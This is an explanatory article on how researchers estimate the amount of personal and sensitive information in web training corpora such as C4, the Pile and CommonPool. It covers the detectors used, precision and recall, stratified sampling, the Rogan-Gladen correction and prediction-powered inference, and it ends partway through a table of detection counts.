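# Estimating how much personal and sensitive information web-scale training corpora contain

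## Personal and sensitive information, and the corpora it is counted in

Developers train large language models and image generators on corpora, which are collections of text and images gathered in bulk from the web. The largest corpora hold billions of web pages or captioned images. The collected material includes names, phone numbers, faces, CVs and medical histories. Nobody has read an entire corpus, so researchers estimate how much of this information it contains. They run an automatic detector over the corpus or a random sample of it, check some of the flagged items by hand, and scale up the result.

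Estimates of how much personal information a corpus contains are useful partly because models sometimes repeat their training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave the open model Pythia-6.9b the words that preceded each of 483 hand-checked instances of personal information, and it reproduced 13.6% of the instances exactly. Counts also guide filtering. For the open corpus described in *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses on web pages with up to five of them and deleted pages with six or more, since a page with that many probably holds other personal information too. Some legal duties also depend on counts. Oregon's privacy law applies mainly to organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common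 Pool of Privacy Problems*.

### Building a web corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls and archives the web. The image corpus DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, shows the usual steps. Its curators gathered Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted each image's address and alt text (the description that site owners attach for accessibility), and removed duplicates. They then downloaded 16.8 billion images. Filters discarded sexual and toxic material, and a face detector located faces so that a script could blur them. Finally, the curators removed images that duplicated those in the test sets they planned to use, which left 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

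CommonPool's curators released a table of links, captions and metadata, without the images. Anyone who wants the images has to scrape them from the web, so two people who do this two years apart get different corpora. When Hong and colleagues tried a sample of the links in April 2025, about a fifth failed.

Text corpora are built in much the same way. For C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the builders took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and removed pages with obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences. These rules, which don't concern personal information, left 364,868,892 documents.

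Corpora vary widely in how many duplicate documents they contain. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora and found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open text corpus, were duplicates. In the Pile, whose builders repeated some sources on purpose, the share was over 60%. C4 had no exact duplicates, but it had clusters of near-identical pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each with its own phone number.

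These corpora are too large for one person to read in full. Without sleeping, a reader would need about 400 years for CommonPool at one second per image-text pair, and nearly 700 years for C4 at one minute per document.

### What counts as personal or sensitive

Personal information is information that identifies a living person or can be linked to one. American agencies usually call it "personally identifiable information", or PII, and the European term is "personal data". The definition includes information that is already public, although some US state laws exempt much of it. Because it is limited to living people, it does not cover a list of dead people's Social Security numbers that turned up in C4.

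Sensitive information is personal information whose exposure does particular harm, such as health, religion, a criminal record, sexual orientation or an identity number. Legal lists of it differ, and Japan's has eleven entries, which include having been the victim of a crime but not sexual orientation. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, repeatedly found texts about sexual orientation and added a label for it. They also point out that sensitive information is hard to find because a text must contain both an identifiable person and a sensitive fact about that person, and the two are often far apart. A page about living with schizophrenia doesn't qualify if it identifies no one who has it.

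People don't fully agree on sensitivity either. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 510 labelled items from *REDACT*, a multilingual test set for detectors. Agreement was about 99% on the type of information but 90.5% on its sensitivity. The kappa for sensitivity was 0.25, which is weak agreement after allowing for chance.

Sensitive content is a separate category of material that is harmful or unlawful to hold whether or not it names anyone, especially sexual images and images of child abuse.

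*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) presents the most detailed scheme for sorting personal information in corpora, drawing on legal definitions from several countries.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-centred | Traits present at birth, mostly hard or impossible to change | Nationality, caste |
| Society-centred | Officially defined statuses that people acquire during life | Immunisation status |
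| Social-based | Membership of a social group | Student of a particular university |
| Character-based | Strings of letters and digits that often single out one person | Email address, credit-card number |
| Records-based | Persistent documents that are not generally available | Health record |
| Situation-based | Facts tied to a time or place | GPS location |

Information in any class can have one of four risk levels. It is low risk if it applies only to a large group, and medium if it applies to a small group without singling anyone out or giving sensitive details. It is high risk if it singles out one person or exposes something sensitive about a small group, and extreme if it singles out one person and reveals a sensitive fact about them. A nationality would be low risk, membership of a softball team medium, an email address high, and an email address beside a diagnosis extreme.

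The level can rise sharply when items that look harmless on their own are combined. Subramani and colleagues cite computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that gender, birth date and postal code together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States.

Most published counts cover only part of the character-based class. Subramani and colleagues chose this class for their case study because the information in it is risky and has fixed formats that make it findable, although they also included personal names, which have no fixed format. Elazar and colleagues counted email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the same three types that Dolma's builders filtered. A corpus with none of these three types could still contain a lot of information about people's illnesses and religious beliefs.

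### The unit of counting

Suppose ten websites each carry the same list of 1,000 phone numbers. A text corpus that includes all ten pages contains 10,000 instances of phone numbers, in 10 documents, but only 1,000 distinct numbers. The number of people is harder to determine. It is 1,000 if each number belongs to a different person, fewer if some people have two numbers or some numbers belong to shops, and more if families share a landline. If one of the ten sites shows the list as a screenshot, the text corpus has only nine documents and 9,000 instances, while an image corpus gains a single image containing all 1,000 numbers.

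Deduplication changes the figures again. Elazar and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates when their text has the same hash, a kind of short fingerprint. Removing duplicates leaves one document and 1,000 instances if the ten copies match exactly, but if each site adds its own header, the hashes differ and all ten stay.

Subramani and colleagues read the 100 documents in C4 with the most detections and found that 31 were large dumps of mobile numbers with their owners' names. The reverse-lookup pages instead have one phone number each, so 1,000 numbers make 1,000 documents.

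The right unit depends on the use. Someone deciding how many pages to delete needs a count of documents. The count of instances probably matters more for estimating the risk that a model repeats a number from its training data, because repetition can make memorisation more likely. Data-protection law is about people, the only one of these units that no detector counts directly.

### Four kinds of detector

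The detector that needs the least computation is a regular expression, a text pattern such as three digits, three digits and four digits, with optional dashes or spaces between them. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured a median time of 0.20 milliseconds per document on short synthetic CVs. At that speed, one machine would process as many documents as C4 contains in about 20 hours, though C4's pages are longer.

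Patterns work when the format is distinctive, as with email addresses. A US Social Security number is just nine digits, so a pattern for it also matches other numbers. The false matches that Subramani and colleagues found included the numbers of books, articles and manufacturing parts. Testing the checksum, an arithmetic check built into many official numbers, greatly reduces such errors. Subramani and colleagues' pattern for international bank account numbers didn't do this, and 7.5% of its matches were correct, compared with 98.5% for Microsoft Presidio, which does. Patterns can't find unfamiliar names, and in Yashwant and colleagues' test they missed all 100 referees named in the CVs.

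Finding names takes a name recogniser, a model that uses the surrounding words. Presidio, the free tool used in several of the audits, finds names with the language-processing library spaCy, finds card numbers and the like with pattern rules, and gives every detection a score (*Hardening x402*, 2026). The scores are not probabilities. A pattern match gets 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, so a cut-off of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the detections that pass are correct.

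Presidio took 37.59 milliseconds per CV. At that speed, the 20-hour job would take more than five months. spaCy labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and Presidio often labelled a single colon in C4 as an IP address. Presidio's results also vary with the material. With some added rules, it found all the personal information in Yashwant and colleagues' 100 CVs, which all followed one layout. On REDACT, which covers 25 languages and 51 types of information, Presidio found 23% of the items that were written out in full.

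Face detectors are the usual tool for images. CommonPool's curators used a free one, SCRFD, and compared it with Amazon's commercial Rekognition. About 24% of SCRFD's detections were wrong, compared with 14% of Rekognition's, and SCRFD missed about 9% of faces, compared with 6% for Rekognition. Hong and colleagues think speed and price plausibly explain the choice of SCRFD. Drawings and cartoons cause false positives, and detectors tend to miss small or dark faces. Writing inside an image must be extracted with optical character recognition before a text detector can check it, and any misread characters carry over into the extracted text.

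Language models are the newest option and the slowest. Some are small and built for this task, such as Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Its intended uses include AI training text, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It tags a whole text in one pass, using eight categories. OpenAI reports that 94% of what it flagged on one standard test was right. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, ran it on legal and medical texts and found that only 25 to 27% was. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 datasets and found that accuracy fell sharply on material unlike its training data, especially in non-Latin scripts. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured its speed at about six chat conversations a second on one graphics processor.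 At that rate, processing as many documents as C4 contains would take close to two years. Their own model, which is smaller, processed about 60 conversations a second.

The extra computing mostly improves judgements about sensitive information. On REDACT's most sensitive items, Presidio found 7%, while the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Minamoto and colleagues estimated how long their detectors would need to process 184 million Japanese texts. A light statistical classifier on eight processor cores would finish within a day, while a mid-sized language model on eight graphics processors would need more than a month. But only 22 to 23% of the texts flagged by the light classifier held sensitive information about an identifiable person, compared with 45 to 47% for the mid-sized model and about 70% for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger one. They suggest running the fast classifier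 over everything and a better model over what it flags. This is sensible, but any sensitive text the fast classifier misses never reaches the better model.

### Precision, recall and specificity

Three ratios describe how well a detector does. Take an invented corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 contain a phone number.

| | Has a phone number | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
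| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged documents that contain a phone number, is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. Recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of documents with a phone number that the detector flags, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity, the share of documents without a phone number that the detector does not flag, is 98,010 out of 99,000, or 99%. The prevalence, the true share of documents with a phone number, is 1%. The apparent prevalence, the share flagged, is 1.89%, nearly twice the true prevalence.

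A detector with 99% specificity can be wrong more than half the time when it flags something, if documents without a phone number are so common that 1% of them outnumber the real finds. Precision therefore depends on the corpus as well as the detector, and a figure measured on one corpus can't be assumed to hold for another. When Elazar and colleagues ran the same phone-number search on different corpora, 92% of the matches they checked in C4 were real, compared with 7% in the image captions of LAION-2B-en.

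Precision is easy to measure by reading a sample of what the detector flagged. Measuring recall requires finding the documents the detector missed, which in the table are 100 among 98,110. Subramani and colleagues could not measure recall because they had no fully labelled text to compare against, and Elazar and colleagues report only precision.

All of these ratios also depend on what counts as personal information, such as whether to include the last four digits of a card number or a shop's phone number. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a standard benchmark under stricter written rules, which require some context for an identity number. The original labels marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", and the new ones did not. The same model output had a recall on Social Security numbers of 92% under the new labels and 24% under the old.

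## Estimating a rare quantity with an imperfect detector

Suppose a corpus holds one billion documents, and one in a thousand contains health information about a named person. An auditor who doesn't know this share has a detector with 80% recall and 99% specificity, which would be respectable for sensitive information. The detector sorts the corpus as follows.

| | Has the information | Has none | Total |
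|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,790,000 |
| Not flagged | 200,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,210,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector flags 1.08% of the documents, more than ten times the true prevalence of 0.1%, and its precision is 7.4%. It classifies 99% of all documents correctly, but a detector that flagged nothing would classify about 99.9% correctly. The auditor knows only that 10,790,000 documents are flagged and 989,210,000 are not, and has to estimate everything else from the 5,000 documents there is time to read.

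### A simple random sample

The simplest method makes no use of the detector. The auditor draws n documents at random, with the same chance for each, and takes the share of hits as the estimate. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the prevalence. With p = 0.1% and n = 5,000 it comes to 0.045 percentage points, almost half the quantity itself. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so 5,000 documents are about as informative about a billion as about a million. The difficulty is rarity, because a sample of 5,000 will contain only about five hits.

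*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) sets a target for content moderation reports: an estimate should fall within 20% of the truth 95% of the time. Meeting this target requires about 96,000 documents at a prevalence of 0.1% and about 2,250 at 4.1%, the prevalence in the paper's test.

Auditors usually report a 95% confidence interval, as Hong and colleagues did for CommonPool. The method for calculating this range should capture the true value in 95% of samples. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few hits. If the sample contains two hits, the interval runs from −0.015% to 0.095%, which includes impossible negative values and excludes the true value. About one sample in eight contains two hits or fewer. Over many samples, the textbook interval contains the true value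 only about 87% of the time.

The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every prevalence for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it never goes below zero. For five hits in 5,000, it runs from 0.043% to 0.234%, or about 430,000 to 2.3 million documents.

If the sample contains no hits, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the prevalence were known exactly. The usual replacement is the rule of three, which takes 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the prevalence when n random documents contain no hits. At prevalence p, the chance of finding no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Five thousand documents without a hit would put the prevalence below 0.06%, which still allows 600,000 documents in a corpus of one billion. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) applied the rule to an automatic check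 on a chatbot that takes food orders. The check caught none of 23 defects that human review had confirmed, so its recall could be as high as 13%.

### Stratified sampling

The detector can help the auditor choose what to read. Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups called strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the stratum:

estimate = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

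standard error = √(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ)

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of the corpus, pₕ its prevalence, p̂ₕ the share of its sampled documents that are hits, and nₕ the number of documents read from it. As long as the auditor reads some documents from every stratum, the estimate is unbiased however the reading is divided, but the standard error can change a lot with the division.

The best division, called Neyman allocation, makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), the size of the stratum times its standard deviation. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The auditor therefore reads more documents from a stratum when it is large and when its documents differ from one another. With flagged and unflagged documents as the two strata, the 5,000 readings divide as follows:

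| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 1.08% | 98.92% |
| Prevalence in the stratum | 7.4% | 0.020% |
| Standard deviation | 0.262 | 0.014 |
| Documents to read | 837 | 4,163 |
| Expected hits | 62 | 0.84 |

The standard error falls from 0.045 to 0.024 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 17,500 documents to match that. Most of the reduction comes from how the auditor allocates the sample across the strata. If the auditor reads in proportion to stratum size, only 54 of the documents are flagged, and the standard error falls only to 0.043. An equal split gives 0.029.

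It makes sense to spend five-sixths of the effort on documents that will yield about one hit, because the unflagged stratum is so large that each hit in its sample represents about 238,000 documents. If the flagged sample comes out exactly as expected, the estimate is 0.080% with no unflagged hit, 0.104% with one and 0.128% with two. The standard error of 0.024 is correct as an average over samples, but a textbook interval built on it would be misleading because each unflagged hit changes the estimate so much.

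An auditor who reads 5,000 documents, all of them flagged, gets a much narrower 95% interval, from 0.072% to 0.088%, but it doesn't contain the true value. This method estimates the expected count, which is the number of detections multiplied by the measured precision. Here the expected count is about 800,000 documents, which leaves out the 200,000 that the detector missed.

Neyman allocation also requires the prevalence in each stratum, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Auditors usually estimate it from a pilot, a small first sample from each stratum. When the items are rare, however, a pilot of 200 unflagged documents will almost certainly contain no hit. The estimated standard deviation will then be zero, and the formula will assign no further reading to the stratum where it is most needed. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary non-hit to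 every pilot. In the running example, with 200 pilot documents in each stratum, the auditor would typically read about 200 flagged and 4,800 unflagged documents in total. The standard error would be 0.028, close to the best possible.

### The cost of measuring recall

The same arithmetic explains why so few audits report recall. Reading 1,000 flagged documents would give a precision estimate of 7.4%, plus or minus 1.6 points. But only about one in 5,000 unflagged documents is a miss, so reading 10,000 of them would turn up about two misses, too few to estimate recall reliably.

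Two misses in 10,000 documents are compatible with anything from about 24,000 to 715,000 missed documents in the corpus. Even if the auditor knew that exactly 800,000 detections were correct, recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. About one sample of 10,000 in eight would contain no misses, and the auditor could then conclude from the rule of three only that recall was above roughly 73%. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require reviewing about 475,000 documents, which would take four years of full-time work at one minute per document.

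Using detector scores reduces the work this takes. Many detectors score each document before applying a cut-off, and unflagged documents that score just below the cut-off are much more likely to be misses than the rest. Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic, using a simple keyword filter as a stand-in for a moderation system. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95% even though its recall was 33%, so they argue that when EU law requires platforms to report "accuracy", it should mean precision and recall. To estimate the recall, they had to find what share of the comments the filter let through were toxic, which was 4.1%.

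They scored those comments with a separate language model, divided them into strata by score, and used a pilot sample to decide how many to read from each. The best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, but the worst choices of strata and allocation saved none. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people label every sampled comment. When they used a stricter definition of toxicity, which made toxic comments rarer, adding strata didn't help because the pilot samples in each stratum were too small.

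In the running example, the possible gain is larger. Suppose the 20 million unflagged documents with the highest scores contain 90% of the misses. With these as a third stratum, Neyman allocation lowers the standard error to 0.013 points. But about one sample in twenty would contain a hit from the remaining 969 million documents, and that hit would add 0.04 points to the estimate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample at Pinterest in which an item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and its number of views, without any division into strata. Each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so the scores affect the estimate's precision without biasing it. A small minimum sampling weight ensures that items with low or missing scores can still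 be selected. If the sampling weights follow the scores too closely, a few items with tiny selection chances dominate the estimate and reduce its precision.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Reading a sample from the corpus is not the only way to correct a detector's count. If someone has already measured its recall and specificity, simple algebra is enough. The detector flags true items at a rate equal to its recall, and flags everything else at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

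apparent prevalence = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen popularised this correction in a 1978 article on medical screening tests. In the running example, the numerator is 0.01079 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00079 and the denominator is 0.79, so the result is exactly 0.1%.

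This works because the recall and specificity in the calculation are exactly right. Small errors have very unequal effects.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.9% | −0.027% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 99.1% | 0.226% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.114% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.089% |

A ten-point error in recall changes the estimate by little more than a tenth, but overstating specificity by just a tenth of a percentage point more than doubles it. Understating specificity by the same amount makes the estimate negative, because at 98.9% specificity the detector would be expected to produce more false alarms than the total number of documents it flagged.

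Negative estimates occur in real studies. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, combined the correction with adjustments for unrepresentative samples and applied it to antibody surveys. In one survey, of North Carolina residents without symptoms, the share of positive tests was lower than the test's estimated false-positive rate. Researchers normally replace a negative estimate with zero. That zero is weak evidence of absence, because the estimated false-positive rate may just have been slightly too high.

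If the 5,000 readings are a random sample and provide both error rates, the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 0.18 points, four times the 0.045 points for the simple random sample that ignores the detector. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about the specificity. To match the simple random sample, the auditor would need about 79,000 documents known to contain no personal health information. Epidemiologists studying COVID-19 could use blood drawn in 2019 or earlier as known negatives, but web corpora have no obvious equivalent.

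Dobi and colleagues use the same algebra to decide when to correct an estimate. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured prevalence.

### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

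Survey statisticians took a different route in the 1970s. Their difference estimator starts from the detector's average over the whole corpus and adds its average error in a random sample of hand-labelled documents:

estimate = (average of the detector's output over the corpus) + (average of human label minus detector's output over the sample)

The labels and the detector's output are both 1 for a document that has the information and 0 for one that doesn't. In the running example, 5,000 random documents would contain about 50 false alarms and one miss, so the estimate would be 1.079% − 1.00% + 0.02%, or 0.099%. This method doesn't require knowing the detector's recall or specificity, and the result is unbiased however bad the detector is.

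In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the same approach to machine-learning researchers under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). It spread quickly, especially for evaluating chatbots with other language models as judges. By comparing the two formulas term by term, Mozer shows that PPI for a mean, and so for a prevalence, is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. An improved version, PPI++, is the generalised regression estimator, also long known in survey sampling.

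Mozer still sees a contribution in PPI, which extends the idea to regression coefficients, quantiles and other quantities and comes with convenient software. The two traditions also differ in what they treat as random. Survey statisticians treat the population as fixed, so the only randomness comes from choosing which items to label. PPI usually treats the data as random draws from an infinite population. The survey view suits an audit of one released corpus, but a claim about next year's crawl would need something closer to PPI's view.

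The method is unbiased, but it can be too noisy to be useful for rare items. The number of false alarms in the sample varies by about seven either way. With 43 false alarms the estimate is 0.24%, and with 57 it is −0.04%. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points, three times what hand labels alone would give. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when this happens. If hand labels cover a small share of the data, PPI has a larger standard error than hand labels alone whenever the variance of the detector's output exceeds twice its covariance with the truth. For a rare item, this happens when the detector's precision is below about one half.

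PPI++ repairs this with a weight λ:

estimate = (average human label in the sample) + λ × (average output over the corpus − average output in the sample)

PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI at λ = 1 and ignores the detector at λ = 0. The best λ here is 0.074, almost the same as the precision, so each flag counts as 7.4% of a document. With that weight, PPI++ is slightly better than hand labels alone. The comparison below is for 5,000 labels and uses the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and the formula for strata above.

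| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from a random sample | 0.18 |
| Difference estimator, or PPI | 0.14 |
| Simple random sample without the detector | 0.045 |
| PPI++ | 0.043 |
| Two strata, Neyman allocation | 0.024 |

Stratification works better because it uses the detector to choose which documents to read. PPI++ still relies on a random sample, which contains about 54 flagged documents, and its formula cannot make up for the hits missing from that sample.

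### Comparisons on real data

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is never less precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as PPI. They also compared the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the data and a language model's judgments for the rest. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. Rogan-Gladen's intervals always contained the true value, but they covered most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

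The judges in that test were poor and the win rates were close to one half. In the simulations, prevalence never went below 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% in the running example. The three estimators rank the same at 0.1%, but the advice to prefer PPI-type methods needs a qualification there, because plain PPI is worse than using no detector.

To get more from the same labels, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the prevalence together with the detector's error rates, and restrict those rates to a range that the hand labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also divided the data by the detector's confidence, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

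*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ separately within each stratum and gives each stratum its own weight. This helps when the automatic rater is better at some kinds of material than others. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) tests a similar combination of stratification and automatic scores on 5,294 student essays scored by ChatGPT. When humans also scored 30% of the essays, choosing those essays by strata rather than at random cut the variance by 16 to 19%.

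Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that correction adds little once the strata are in place. They used collections of human judgements about chatbot answers, where they could check every estimate against the full set of labels. After they divided the items into ten strata by score, the best correction of this type reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5%. They suggest starting with strata, reading items from each in proportion to its size, and averaging the human labels.

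For rare personal information, their advice to allocate proportionally is probably wrong. It suits their data, where both outcomes are common, but in the running example it loses nearly all the benefit. Their warnings about unequal allocation still apply. Unequal allocation increased the error when human labels varied within strata that had confident scores, because those strata got too few readings. When they used a pilot to set the allocation and reused its labels in the estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time.

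### Error rates that don't transfer

Rogan-Gladen is attractive because it uses recall and specificity, which, unlike precision, don't depend on how common an item is in the corpus. They do vary with the kind of text, as Presidio's uneven results on different test sets showed, so an auditor who takes both rates from a benchmark assumes that the benchmark resembles the corpus.

Suppose half of the billion documents are prose, on which the detector never raises a false alarm, and half are computer code full of long numbers, on which its specificity is 98%. Its average specificity is still 99%. An auditor who tested the detector only on prose would assume a specificity of 100% and estimate a prevalence of 1.35%, more than thirteen times the true value. An auditor who tested it only on code would assume 98% and estimate a prevalence of −1.18%.

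*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the problem can reverse a comparison. It measures a judge's quality by recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates indicated with high confidence that the better model was worse. In simulations, a large enough gap in judge quality between models left the corrected comparison further from the truth than the raw one. Comparing two corpora with one set of error rates carries the same risk.

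PPI can also give biased results. Mozer works through a case where a researcher pools the labels from two groups, corrects both groups by the same average error, and then compares them. Any difference between the groups' true error rates biases the comparison by the same amount, and extra labels don't reduce that bias. Correcting each group with its own labels removes it. PPI also requires that the labelled documents are a random sample of the corpus and that the detector wasn't trained on them. Song and colleagues found that training the detector on the labelled documents produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

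A random sample from the corpus itself solves the transfer problem, but studies often can't get one for every group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used a language model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and corrected its counts with the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The error rates came from 164 hand-checked pairs of comments. None of these pairs compared two human reviewers, but the study applied the error rates to such pairs too, which it describes as "a plausible but untested assumption".

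No correction can recover the true prevalence from a detector that flags nothing. If a detector has no pattern for a particular country's identity numbers and flags none, the apparent prevalence is zero, and Rogan-Gladen returns zero or less whatever the true prevalence is. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their ordering chatbot, whose check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people had found 23 defects.

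### Clusters and duplicates

The standard errors above assume that the auditor draws documents one at a time from the whole corpus. It is easier to take a few files of the corpus or a few hundred websites and read several pages from each. Pages from one site tend to be alike, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different sites. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that treating items within such groups as independent understates the variance.

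Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m pages, where ρ is the correlation between pages in a group. With ten pages from each of 500 sites and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 5,000 pages then give about as much precision as 1,800 independent pages would, and the standard error of the simple estimate rises from 0.045 to 0.075 points. One remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the interval, as the study of AI reviewers did with papers.

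Merad and colleagues also suggest at least 50 labels per stratum or group before relying on normal-curve intervals. That minimum is too lenient for rare items, because the reliability of these intervals depends on the number of hits. The unflagged stratum in the running example has 4,163 labels but only 0.84 expected hits.

Clustering makes estimates even less reliable when the auditor counts instances instead of documents. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes a million with phone numbers, of which 999,000 have one number each and 1,000 are lists of 1,000 numbers. The lists then hold half of all the numbers. A random sample of 5,000 documents from the corpus misses every list 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is then about one million instances, half the true figure. In the other 0.5% of samples, it is about 200 million. The auditor could not detect the problem from a typical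 sample. The strata should therefore separate documents by their number of detections, with the longest lists in a stratum small enough to read completely. Some form of stratification is already used for text corpora, including in an audit of the Pile.

Duplicates inflate any estimate of the number of distinct texts or people, though they don't bias the share of documents, since each copy is a document. A sample of 5,000 documents from a billion will rarely include two copies of the same page, so the auditor has to search the whole corpus for each hit and count its copies. When estimating distinct documents, the auditor should count a hit with c copies as 1/c. Copies can also put the same page in both the detector's training data and the labelled sample, which makes the detector look better than it is.

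### Mistakes by human readers

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. If a reader wrongly marks one clean document in a thousand, a simple random sample of 5,000 will contain about five real hits and five false ones, and the estimate will double. Reading more documents narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error. A second reader can check the ten hits in a few minutes, which is worth doing in any audit of rare items.

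Documents the reader missed are harder to find, because someone would have to read the other 4,990 again. Readers often miss things even when they work carefully. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently check 80 conversations for defects, one flagged 15 and the other nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of these one annotator had missed a real defect.

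## Counts of email addresses, phone numbers and names in text corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the contents of C4 but does not count the personal information in it. Dodge and colleagues thought it likely that C4 contained such information, and left the counting to future work. They hosted a copy of C4 that anyone could download. Before then, outsiders had to recreate it from its builders' scripts, which cost thousands of dollars to run. Google's patent search had supplied more text than any other website, and 58,394 pages came from US military sites. The filter for obscene words had removed pages that mention sexual orientation at a higher rate than pages that mention race or ethnicity, so C4 probably contains less information about sexual orientation than the web pages it was drawn from.

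### The first counts

In 2023, Subramani and colleagues ran two detectors over every document in C4 and in the Pile, which combines 22 smaller collections of research papers, subtitles, legal texts, web pages and other material. The detectors were Presidio and a set of text patterns they wrote themselves. The table shows the raw detections, in millions.

| Type | C4, Presidio | C4, patterns | Pile, Presidio | Pile, patterns |
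|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1,445 | – | 3,273 | – |
| Phone number | 19.6 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 74.4 |
| Email address | 9.1 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| US bank account number | 7.1 | – | 69.8 | – |
| US Social Security number | 2.4 | 5.3 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| IP address | 1.9 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
| Credit-card number | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 19.1 |
| International bank account number | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 1.6 |

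No patterns were written for names or US bank account numbers, because any pattern would have matched far too much text. Names make up 97% of Presidio's detections in C4 and 96% in the Pile, so its total across all types is mostly a count of names.

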